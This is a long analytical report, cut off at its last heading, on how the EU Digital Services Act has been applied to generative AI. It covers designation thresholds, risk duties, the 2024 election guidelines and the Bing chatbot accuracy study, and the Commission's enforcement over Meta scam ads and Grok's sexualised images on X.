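# The EU Digital Services Act applied to generative AI, 2023 to 2026

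## What the Digital Services Act requires of the largest services, and where generative AI enters

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union regulation that sets duties for online intermediaries, meaning companies that transmit, store or help people find information that others supply. Every intermediary has some duties, and the largest platforms and search engines have many more. They must identify the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks, pay an outside auditor to check the work, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these largest services and can fine them.

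The EU adopted the regulation in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation's opening recital cites social networks and online marketplaces as examples of new services that needed new rules, and much of its vocabulary (hosting, content moderation, recommender systems) comes from those kinds of services. Since 2024 the Commission has nonetheless applied the regulation to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. How far it can do so depends largely on the wording of a few articles.

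### Which services carry the strictest duties

Article 33 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the threshold for the largest services at 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The service must also be an online platform or an online search engine as defined in Article 3, and the Commission must adopt a decision designating it. An online platform stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. An online search engine lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and returns results "in any format". An AI service that fits neither definition cannot be designated, however many people use it.

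Companies count their own users and, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page on very large services, must update the published figure at least every six months. If the Commission relies on other information, it first gives the company ten working days to respond. The strict duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation. If a service stays below 45 million users for a full year, the Commission must withdraw the designation, and the strict duties lapse. The Commission's list of designated services includes one such case, the pornographic platform Stripchat in May 2025.

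The European Commission made the first designations on 25 April 2023. Its *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023) names 17 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter (now X), and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. Their duties began on 25 August 2023, as Agence Europe's *DSA rules for very large online platforms and search engines* reported. The Act began to apply to other platforms on 17 February 2024, with lighter rules and oversight by national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, as the Commission's *Digital Services Act starts applying to all online platforms in the EU* (2024) explains. By late 2026, the group subject to the strictest rules had grown to 28 services.

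### Assessing and reducing the risks

Most of the argument about generative AI takes place around Article 34. It obliges the provider of a very large service to assess any systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", or from the use people make of it. Article 3, which holds the definitions, has none for "systemic risk". Article 34 lists categories instead:

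- the dissemination of illegal content through the service, such as child sexual abuse material or illegal hate speech
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical and mental well-being

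Of the listed risks, only the one on illegal content depends on dissemination. The others concern actual or foreseeable effects, and recital 84 extends the risk assessment to lawful material that contributes to them. Under that wording, a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice in a private conversation would seem to raise a risk that its provider must assess, even though nobody has published anything.

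Providers must weigh how severe and probable each risk is. Under Recital 79, they could consider how many people it might affect and how hard it would be to undo. They must also examine their recommender systems, "any other relevant algorithmic system", moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling, and how outsiders might manipulate the service, for instance with bots.

The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and another is due at least once a year after that. A provider must also carry one out before it deploys any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. This matters for AI because companies add AI features much more often than once a year. The regulation does not define a critical impact or require the Commission's approval before launch, so in practice the provider decides whether a new feature qualifies, and the Commission can dispute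 that decision later. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national coordinators and the Commission work together, omits the word "critical" in its second yearly report on systemic risks, which refers to functionalities "likely to have an impact on the risks". That wording would cover far more launches, but the Board says that nothing in the report is guidance on compliance, so it probably carries no legal weight.

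The provider sends each assessment to the Commission and the national coordinator once it is complete. The public may wait much longer, because Article 42 allows the provider to publish up to three months after it receives its yearly audit report. The provider may also remove confidential material from the published version.

Article 35 then requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified in their assessment, with particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights. It lists eleven examples, including redesigning a feature, testing algorithms and checking users' ages, but a provider may choose other measures if they work. One example that applies directly to generative AI is prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. The example does not mention text, which is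 most of what a chatbot produces. The Commission may also issue guidelines on particular risks, as it did for elections in March 2024.

### Auditors and researchers

Providers write their own risk assessments and have an incentive to understate the risks, so Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the provider's expense. The auditor must not have sold the provider other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, and its fee must not depend on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor also makes recommendations. It cannot compel the provider to change anything, but the provider must set out within one month how it will follow the recommendations or justify not doing so.

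Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national coordinator can obtain data from providers to study systemic risks in the EU and judge whether the mitigation measures are adequate. They must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and handle the data securely. A provider has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the ground that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate paragraph gives researchers access to data that is already public on the service.

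The supplementary rules that open non-public data to researchers took effect on 29 October 2025 (Politis, *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*), more than two years after the first services came under the DSA. By then the Commission had provisionally found fault with researchers' access to data at four platforms (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*).

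### From a question to a fine

Enforcement usually begins with a request for information under Article 67. The Commission can send one before it opens any case, and sending one is not a finding of breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can make a simple request or a request by decision. A company can be fined for ignoring a request only if it was made by decision, but a false, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine in either case. Radel-Cormann (2024), in *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*, describes how the Commission used this power in March 2024 to ask eight services about generative AI.

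When the Commission suspects an infringement, it can open formal proceedings under Article 66. The national coordinators then lose their power to act on the matter. The Commission opened the first proceedings, against X, on 18 December 2023, drawing on X's risk assessment, its transparency report and its replies to an earlier request, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission can thus use documents that the DSA requires from a company to open a case against it. It can also inspect premises, order a company to preserve documents and demand explanations of its algorithms.

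Article 70 allows the Commission to order interim measures during an investigation if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only a prima facie (first-sight) finding of infringement. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list includes one threat of such measures and no order. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose them over TikTok Lite, a version of the app. Two days later a commissioner commented on TikTok's suspension of the features at issue. In August 2024 the Commission accepted binding commitments without needing a final finding of breach, a fast outcome by DSA standards.

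The Commission normally next sends the company preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view that the company has broken the law and the remedies it is considering. The company has at least 14 days to reply and can see the Commission's file, except for business secrets and internal documents. The company can offer commitments at any point in the proceedings. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the Commission closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the company supplied misleading information or if the facts change materially.

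Otherwise the Commission either closes the case or adopts a non-compliance decision under Article 73. A non-compliance decision orders the company to comply and can include a fine of up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also fine a company up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for obstructing an inspection. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. A company that has breached the special duties of very large services must also submit an action plan, which must include an independent audit of how the company carries it out. As a last resort, if serious harm persists, the Commission can ask the national coordinator to seek a restriction of access to the service. The Court of Justice of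 the European Union can cancel, lower or raise any fine.

These articles set no deadline for finishing an investigation. There is a five-year limitation period for fines, but each investigative step restarts it, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission's list gives the dates of the three fines to November 2026:

| Service | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months from opening to fine |
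|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | about 24 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | about 19 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | about 28 |

None of the three is a generative AI case. The fine on the shopping platform Temu is the closest in law. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* presents it as a case on risk assessment and mitigation, duties the Commission also invokes for AI. X's fine led to an action plan for its advertising archive and its arrangements for researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*.

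Outsiders can follow the dates of enforcement steps more easily than the reasoning behind them. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a journal article that uses X as its case study, calls the enforcement process substantially opaque because the Commission publishes few legal documents on its methods, sources and results.

### Three ways in for generative AI

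The simplest way generative AI comes under the DSA is when users make something with an AI tool and post it on a designated platform. The tool may belong to a company that has no duties under the DSA, but the platform's provider is responsible for how the material spreads and for its own response. A fake video that a user uploads is user content like any other, and the regulation's example on marking generated images, audio and video fits it exactly. The European Board for Digital Services reports that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some of the largest services.

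With embedded AI, the provider builds a generative feature into the designated service itself, as X did with the chatbot Grok. The provider then supplies both the means of making the content and the place to post it. Article 34 covers the design and functioning of the service and its related systems, so the Commission need not show that the chatbot would qualify for designation by itself. It must still show that the feature is part of the service or a related system, a term Article 3 does not define. The duty to assess risks before launch also applies most clearly to embedded AI, because adding an image generator to a social network is plausibly a change with a critical impact.

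Finally, a chatbot can itself be the designated service. The only example so far is ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with duties from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is not part of a social network, and the DSA's definitions fit it less well. The DSA defines hosting as the storage of information that a user provides, and content moderation as action against illegal or forbidden material that users provide, but a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model. A private answer also does not obviously count as "dissemination to the public", which in Article 3 means making a user's information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. "Online platform" is therefore an awkward label for a chatbot, and "online search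 engine" is more promising.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and general-purpose AI models, puts duties on those who develop and deploy AI. It has its own definition of "systemic risk", which is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and their large effects across the EU market or society.

There are three positions on how these laws should apply. The first, held by the Commission, is that the DSA's existing duties already cover generative AI. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports the Commission's conclusion that a chatbot which pulls live results from the internet functions as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this reading in February. The second position is that the DSA fits the technology badly, because so much of it assumes that content comes from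 users, and that AI law should take the lead. Even the boundaries of the service are open to argument. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* treats whether ChatGPT's live search is an independent service as the key question. The third position is that the law is sufficient but enforced too slowly. Its supporters can point to the designation of ChatGPT. The Commission aimed to settle this in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but completed it on 31 August. The Commission rejects the general charge of slowness. Its executive vice-president for technology, Virkkunen (2025), told the European Parliament that its action under the DSA was "swift and decisive".

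## The Commission's position in 2024: election guidelines and information requests

The Commission's case for applying the DSA to generative AI starts from the wording of Articles 34 and 35, which list harms, such as damage to elections, regardless of the technology that causes them. In a memo on the 2024 European elections, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, restated the duty of the largest services to reduce risks that stem from their "design, functioning or use". On this reading, a chatbot on a search results page is part of a service's design and uploading a fake recording is a use of the service, so the regulation needed no amendment when generative AI arrived.

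The timing strengthened this argument, because the EU was due to elect a new Parliament on 6 to 9 June 2024 and had not finished adopting the AI Act, while the DSA already applied to the largest services. A year after the vote, the European Commission wrote that the providers of these services were "already subject to a clear obligation" to assess and reduce risks to elections, "including when linked to the spread of manipulated content". The DSA was written with the spread of content in mind, so it is easier to apply to spreading manipulated content than to making it. Some of these services also offered tools that make content, and in March 2024 the Commission asked about those as well.

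### The questions to eight services

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information to two search engines, Bing and Google Search, and to six platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The Associated Press' *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms how they're reducing generative AI risks* (2024) described them as questionnaires. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024) quotes the three risks that the Commission named:

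- false answers by chatbots, often called "hallucinations"
- the viral spread of deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video that pass for real
- automated manipulation of services that can mislead voters

The Commission asked the companies for answers and internal documents on their risk assessments and mitigation measures for generative AI in nine areas: elections, illegal content, fundamental rights, gender-based violence, minors, mental well-being, personal data, consumer protection and intellectual property. The questions covered the creation and dissemination of AI content. The companies had until 5 April to answer the election questions and until 26 April to answer the rest.

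These were simple requests, so a company that ignored one risked no fine. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that the Commission depends on the providers for information it cannot get any other way.

On 8 May 2024, the Commission sent X a further request for information as part of the proceedings it had opened against the company in December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) notes that X had already answered questions about its measures on generative AI. The Commission now asked for details of X's risk assessment for introducing generative AI tools in the EU, with a deadline of 17 May. This was well before it opened proceedings over Grok. It also asked about content moderation. X's transparency report had shown that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced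 the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to 7.

### What the election guidelines recommend

The Commission consulted on draft election guidelines for very large online platforms (VLOPs) and search engines (VLOSEs) from 8 February to 7 March 2024, received 77 replies and published the resulting text later in March. It formally adopted the guidelines on 26 April, according to its *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024).

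The Official Journal version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) has one list of measures for services where people can create deceptive AI content and another for services where people can spread it. A social network with a built-in image generator falls under both.

| Concern | Services that can create AI content | Services that can spread it |
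|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Put watermarks, metadata or similar marks in the output | Detect those marks in what users post |
| Labelling | Show the sources behind a text answer where possible | Label deepfakes clearly, give users labelling tools, and keep the label on when others share the item |
| Reliable information | Base election answers on official sources as far as possible, and quote sources accurately | Share deceptive items with fact-checkers and reduce their reach |
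| Warnings and education | Warn users of possible errors and point them to authoritative sources | Explain in media literacy campaigns how generative AI works and how people can misuse it |
| Testing | Have internal and outside testers try to make the system fail before release (red-teaming), then release it in stages | Test whether labels work before introducing them |
| Misuse | Filter out prompts that break the provider's election rules | Adopt and enforce rules on AI falsehoods about the election process, and require labels on AI-made advertisements |

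The Commission recommends that services in the first group "have" their measures in place, and that services in the second group "consider" theirs. It was therefore, if anything, slightly firmer about creation, where the DSA's reach is less obvious. Both lists apply only as far as the measures are technically feasible.

The recommendation on sources partly fills a gap in the regulation, whose example on marking AI content leaves out text. The Commission also wanted providers to measure how accurately their systems answer election questions, but it set no maximum error rate. It recommended that providers assess the effect on free expression, including parody and satire, before banning any kind of deceptive but legal AI content. Election measures should be working one to six months before the electoral period, depending on the risk, and continue for at least a month after the vote.

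### What a provider that departs from them must show

The guidelines are not binding, because Article 35 only allows the Commission to present best practices and recommend measures. A provider can therefore reject a recommendation and still comply with the law. The Commission says in the Official Journal text that its list of measures is not exhaustive and that the right measures depend on the service. It calls them best practices "at this moment in time" and reserves the right to amend or withdraw them.

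The press release was tougher than the Official Journal text, which does not place a burden of proof on providers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* quotes the release as requiring a provider that does not follow the guidelines to prove to the Commission that its own measures are "equally effective". If the Commission doubts those measures, it can open proceedings, according to the copy of the release in CDE Almería's *Commission publishes guidelines for the mitigation of systemic risks online for elections*. Zara's *Indefinitions and good intentions* criticises the combination of non-mandatory guidelines and a requirement that providers justify departing from them.

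The criticism seems to describe the pressure on companies fairly. The legal burden is probably weaker than it sounds, because the Commission can only fine a provider for breaching the regulation, and a press release cannot add obligations to it. It is also hard to prove or disprove that other measures are "equally effective" when nobody has measured how effective the recommended ones are.

### Bing's election answers

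Outsiders had already measured the problem on only one of the eight services, Bing. *Generative AI and elections* (2023), by the non-profit organisations AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, reports a test of Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing's search results. Between 21 August and 2 October 2023, the researchers asked it about three elections due that October: the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse.

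Political scientists, other academics and local journalists helped to draft questions that a voter might plausibly ask, on candidates, polls, how to vote and what the parties stood for. Automated browsers then put the questions to Bing Chat, with language and country settings to match local voters and the chatbot's default style. The researchers had written 3,515 prompts, but Bing's defences against automated access limited them to 867. By repeating these they collected 5,759 answers, and thirteen coders classified 1,374 of them:

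| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a factual error | 420 | 31% |
| Evaded the question | 538 | 39% |
| Accurate | 416 | 30% |

The errors included wrong election dates, wrong poll figures and candidates who had retired. Some were more serious, such as an invented story that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobby group funded by drug companies. The chatbot often cited sources that had reported the facts correctly. Its answers were accurate 52% of the time in English, 28% in German and 19% in French, and they did not improve as the elections came closer.

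More than half of the coded answers concerned Switzerland, which is outside the EU, but this hardly affects the error rate. Among the answers about Bavaria and Hesse alone, 187 of 630 (30%) contained errors. The study's other limits are more serious. Usually only one coder judged each answer, and the study did not compare the answers with ordinary search results. It also cannot show how many voters asked such questions or believed the answers. The figures describe a 2023 system, so they do not show how accurate chatbots are in 2026.

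AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics shared six of the problem prompts with Microsoft, which said it had corrected some answers. In a small retest about a month later, the chatbot gave better poll figures and declined to recommend Telegram channels, having earlier suggested extremist ones. It still made up scandals in two of three attempts. Microsoft's first DSA transparency report for Bing, published on 6 November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat once and did not explain how the company would reduce the risk to elections.

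Microsoft answered the Commission's March 2024 request, but the Commission considered the answer incomplete. On 17 May 2024 it demanded internal documents and data that Microsoft had not disclosed. It made this request by decision, so Microsoft could be fined for not replying. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) names two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer, and gives a deadline of 27 May. The Commission said it suspected that Bing may have breached the DSA over false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation, but did not mention the chatbot test. A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company had been "fully cooperating" with the voluntary request and was taking measures to reduce the risks.

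The Commission said it would decide on next steps, possibly formal proceedings, after assessing Microsoft's reply. In its later review of the elections, it did not say whether Microsoft had handed over the documents or whether they had resolved its suspicion. Microsoft was not among the three companies the Commission had fined under the DSA by November 2026. The Bing case shows that the Commission was willing to treat a chatbot's own answers as a DSA risk, but not that Microsoft broke the law or what a search engine must do to comply.

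### The elections of June 2024

The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) concludes that the vote ran smoothly overall, "without any major incidents". AI played a small part in the disinformation that fact-checkers found, featuring in about 4% of the cases they checked in the weeks before the vote and 5% in the preceding months. Sophisticated deepfakes were rare. The Commission describes cruder material, such as obviously edited videos and pictures of politicians with misleading captions.

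Civil society groups also found 131 instances of undeclared AI content from political parties in France, Belgium and Italy. AI Forensics' *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for April to July 2024 names Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes among the French parties that used AI-generated images. This content came from domestic campaigners posting under their own names, a different problem from the foreign deepfakes that many people had feared.

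The evidence does not show that the guidelines were the reason the European elections avoided massive online disinformation. The platforms' measures may have worked, or people may have overestimated the threat. The European Board for Digital Services reported in July 2024 that platforms had responded well to warnings, including on generative AI. But Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation according to EDPB report* (the headline has the wrong initials for the Board) adds that nobody could link improvements at companies such as Meta directly to the guidelines.

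The 4% figure is also a share of what fact-checkers examined, which is mostly public material. They would not normally see a chatbot's wrong answer in a private chat. The review contains no error rate for chatbots, so the elections provide very little evidence on whether false answers, the first risk the Commission named in March 2024, were a problem.

### Can anyone check?

The review mentions the requests to the eight services but gives no results from them. The main objection to the Commission's approach in 2024 is that it relied on guidance that companies could decline to follow and on answers that the public could not read. Quaritsch argues in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* that gaps in transparency still make the platforms' measures difficult to evaluate.

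Outside tests are only a partial substitute, because companies can dispute the method. When AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again before German state elections, Google replied that the researchers had used a developer interface and that it could not reproduce the answers they got in its app. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* also reports Google's statement that its chatbot, Gemini, had blocked election questions as intended in internal tests, which outsiders cannot verify.

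The Commission has reasonable grounds for confidentiality, since a request for information is a step in an investigation and companies are unlikely to hand over internal documents freely if rivals can read them. To make more information public, the Commission recommended in its guidelines that providers review their measures after each election, with figures on response times and the reach of the content they acted against, and publish a version of the review. But this too was only a recommendation, and the Commission may require providers to submit the full reports confidentially.

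The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in March 2026 that its election measures had contributed to "heightened preparedness, easier exchange of information and quick detection" of incidents. These claims are about process and do not show whether Copilot gave voters the right election date.

The yearly reports on systemic risk have not closed the gap. The first, in November 2025, judged the platforms' risk management generally effective but drew on the platforms' own data, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The second, in 2026, also used independent research. It describes measures including programmes to protect public figures from fraudsters who use AI to copy their image, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Odbor za digitalne storitve sprejel drugo letno poročilo o sistemskih tveganjih*.

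### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The clearest enforcement result so far for the Commission's 2024 position concerns that kind of fraud rather than elections. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times.

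The Commission's first complaint is that Meta's risk assessment did not properly analyse how likely and severe the risk was, or the tactics that scammers use repeatedly. The Commission gives the example of advertisements with AI-generated or manipulated content in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. People who click usually reach a fraudulent page, which may ask for their payment details.

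The second complaint is about mitigation. According to the European Commission, the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and it gave users poor tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, training human reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks.

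This is good evidence that the DSA needed no amendment. The Commission relied on the ordinary duties to assess and reduce risks, and AI impersonation is just one of the scammers' methods. A scam that used a crudely edited photograph would raise the same issue. The case also weakens the objection about secrecy a little, because the Commission says it used Meta's replies to requests for information, along with outside evidence and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. It does not say whether those replies include the answers from spring 2024.

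The Commission opened these proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a provisional view, to which Meta can still reply. The findings concern material that advertisers supply to the platform, so they do not settle what a provider must do when its own AI tool makes an image.

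## X and Grok: the main test of the Commission's position

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X when the scandal over Grok's images broke. X has been building Grok into its platform since 2024, according to the Commission's announcement of its investigation, which IT-Online published in full. Users can have it write text, make images or explain the background to a post. The same company owned both the tool that made the images and the network that published them, so if the DSA's existing duties cover generative AI anywhere, they should cover Grok on X.

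### From antisemitic posts to sexualised images

The Commission questioned X about Grok before the sexual images appeared. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information, partly about antisemitic content that Grok's account had generated in mid-2025. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) dates the questions about antisemitism to November and X's answers to December, so the Commission may have asked twice.

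In late December Musk announced a feature that let people use Grok to edit images on X with one click. Users began asking Grok's account to undress real women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Interest had jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

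On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its maker admits. X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, telling TechSpot that the company removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make such content faces the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

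On 5 January the Commission called the images unlawful and appalling. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, GDN Online reported. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, but did not open an investigation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had doubts about X's compliance and might need to ask for the documents later.

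X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, no matter who asked. Conger and colleagues found soon afterwards that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app or website.

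### How many images there were

The most quoted figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It is an extrapolation from 101 images found in a random sample of 20,000, drawn from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool picked out the photorealistic sexualised images. For images of children, researchers also checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18.

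The New York Times made a separate estimate from its own data. AI Forensics published a third, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January, during the surge.

| Study | Images examined | Who or what classified them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million | AI tool, with manual review for children | 65% sexualised (about 3 million in all); 0.5% sexualised images of children (about 23,300 in all) |
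| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with manual review of a selection | At least 41% sexualised images of women (about 1.8 million of 4.4 million) |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Google's Gemini model, for age | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The 2% and 0.5% figures do not conflict. AI Forensics counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not they were sexualised, and used a model to estimate their age.

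The centre's sample contained only 101 cases, so the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, before any mistakes in classification. The centre's definition of "sexualised" matters more. It covered any image showing someone in a sexual position, with sexual fluids, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Some of the 23,000 images may legally be child sexual abuse material, but the centre did not count such material and took steps to avoid viewing it. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) therefore overstates the finding in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by referring to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The centre also did not examine the prompts, so it cannot say how many people had consented or how many of the original pictures were already sexual. Its totals cover the whole of X, while the DSA concerns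 risks in the EU.

The centre is hardly neutral. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and although a court dismissed the case, an appeal was pending in January 2026. The US government has also sanctioned its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, according to *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026). But the New York Times also reached a figure in the millions, using different data and a narrower definition, so the overall scale seems reliable. The number for children has less independent support.

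X was also slow to remove images Grok had made. Of the 101 images of children in the sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that people could still open an image through its direct URL after X took the post down.

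### What the Commission alleges

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), describes two suspected failures related to Grok, which together involve three DSA articles.

Under Article 34, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of putting Grok's functions into the platform. The risks it names are the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The illegal content includes manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. Grok's account posted the images publicly, so this case does not raise the question of whether a private chatbot answer counts as "dissemination".

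Article 35 required X to take adequate steps against those risks. The January restrictions do not settle whether it did, because X introduced them after millions of images had appeared. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported in the press and cited by Vergnolle. If that is right, X will struggle to describe its safeguards as proportionate to a tool with tens of millions of users.

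The Commission also suspects that X did not carry out a risk assessment for Grok's functions and send it to the Commission before launching them. It cites Article 34 and Article 42(2), which is part of the DSA's article on reporting. This looks like the easiest allegation to prove, because whether X sent a report beforehand is a simple question of fact. The only real argument is whether the functions were "likely to have a critical impact". Grok's output on X rose about fourteenfold within days, which is good evidence of the impact. X could reply that the likelihood must be judged as it stood before launch, and that nobody foresaw the surge. That reply would be weak, because the image editor worked on any stranger's photograph.

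On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 case against X to all systemic risks from the platform's recommender systems, including those from X's announced switch to a system based on Grok. The extension concerns how X chooses the posts people see, so a finding on it would not decide whether X is liable for the images. The recommender case may be legally simpler, because Article 34 mentions recommender systems by name.

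### Whether Grok belongs to X's service

X has a duty to assess Grok only if Grok is part of the X service or one of its "related systems", a term the DSA does not define. The Commission describes its target as "Grok's functionalities" in X. That phrase clearly covers the edit button and the public account, but it is less clear whether it covers the separate app and website.

Vergnolle draws on corporate law to study the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and treats Grok as three variants rather than a single service. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that either way X should have covered it in its yearly risk assessments. None of X's three published reports mentioned it. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define clearly what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will.

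This argument seems right for the January images. People used Grok from within X, often to alter photographs that other users had posted there, and the answer appeared as a post, so Grok seems to have been part of how X worked that week. The argument needs more support for Grok's own app and website, because sharing an owner and a model does not by itself make one product a system of the other.

The reports' omission of Grok also needs some qualification. The first report, X (2023), cannot count against the company, because the Commission says X began deploying Grok only in 2024. The relevant reports are X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024) and its successor, X (2025). The 2025 report has a section on child sexual abuse material, which was an obvious place to discuss an image generator. However, according to the blogger Kogon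 in *DSA News*, X blacked out much of the public version of that report, so the Commission may hold passages on Grok that outsiders cannot see.

Vergnolle quotes one of X's published reports as calling child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" while rating its spread a "low risk item", on the ground that X had the risk under control. The reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. Neither would do much to protect a child who has no account and whose photograph someone else uploads.

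X has publicly blamed the users who prompt Grok for illegal images. This does not answer the allegation, because a provider has to assess foreseeable misuse of its service even if those users are also breaking the law.

A stronger defence may come from a different lawsuit. X.AI Holdings, a company in Musk's group, is challenging an earlier DSA fine, partly by arguing that it is not the "provider" of X. Three of the eight pleas summarised in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) dispute that the Commission can hold the company liable for X, arguing either that it never received a designation decision or that the Commission wrongly treated Musk and his companies as a single economic entity. In the Grok case, the Commission describes the chatbot as a tool "developed by the provider of X". If the court reads "provider" narrowly, that description becomes harder to defend, and any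 fine might have to be based on a smaller turnover. X's operating company would still have to assess the systems connected to its platform, whoever built them.

### Whether the restrictions held

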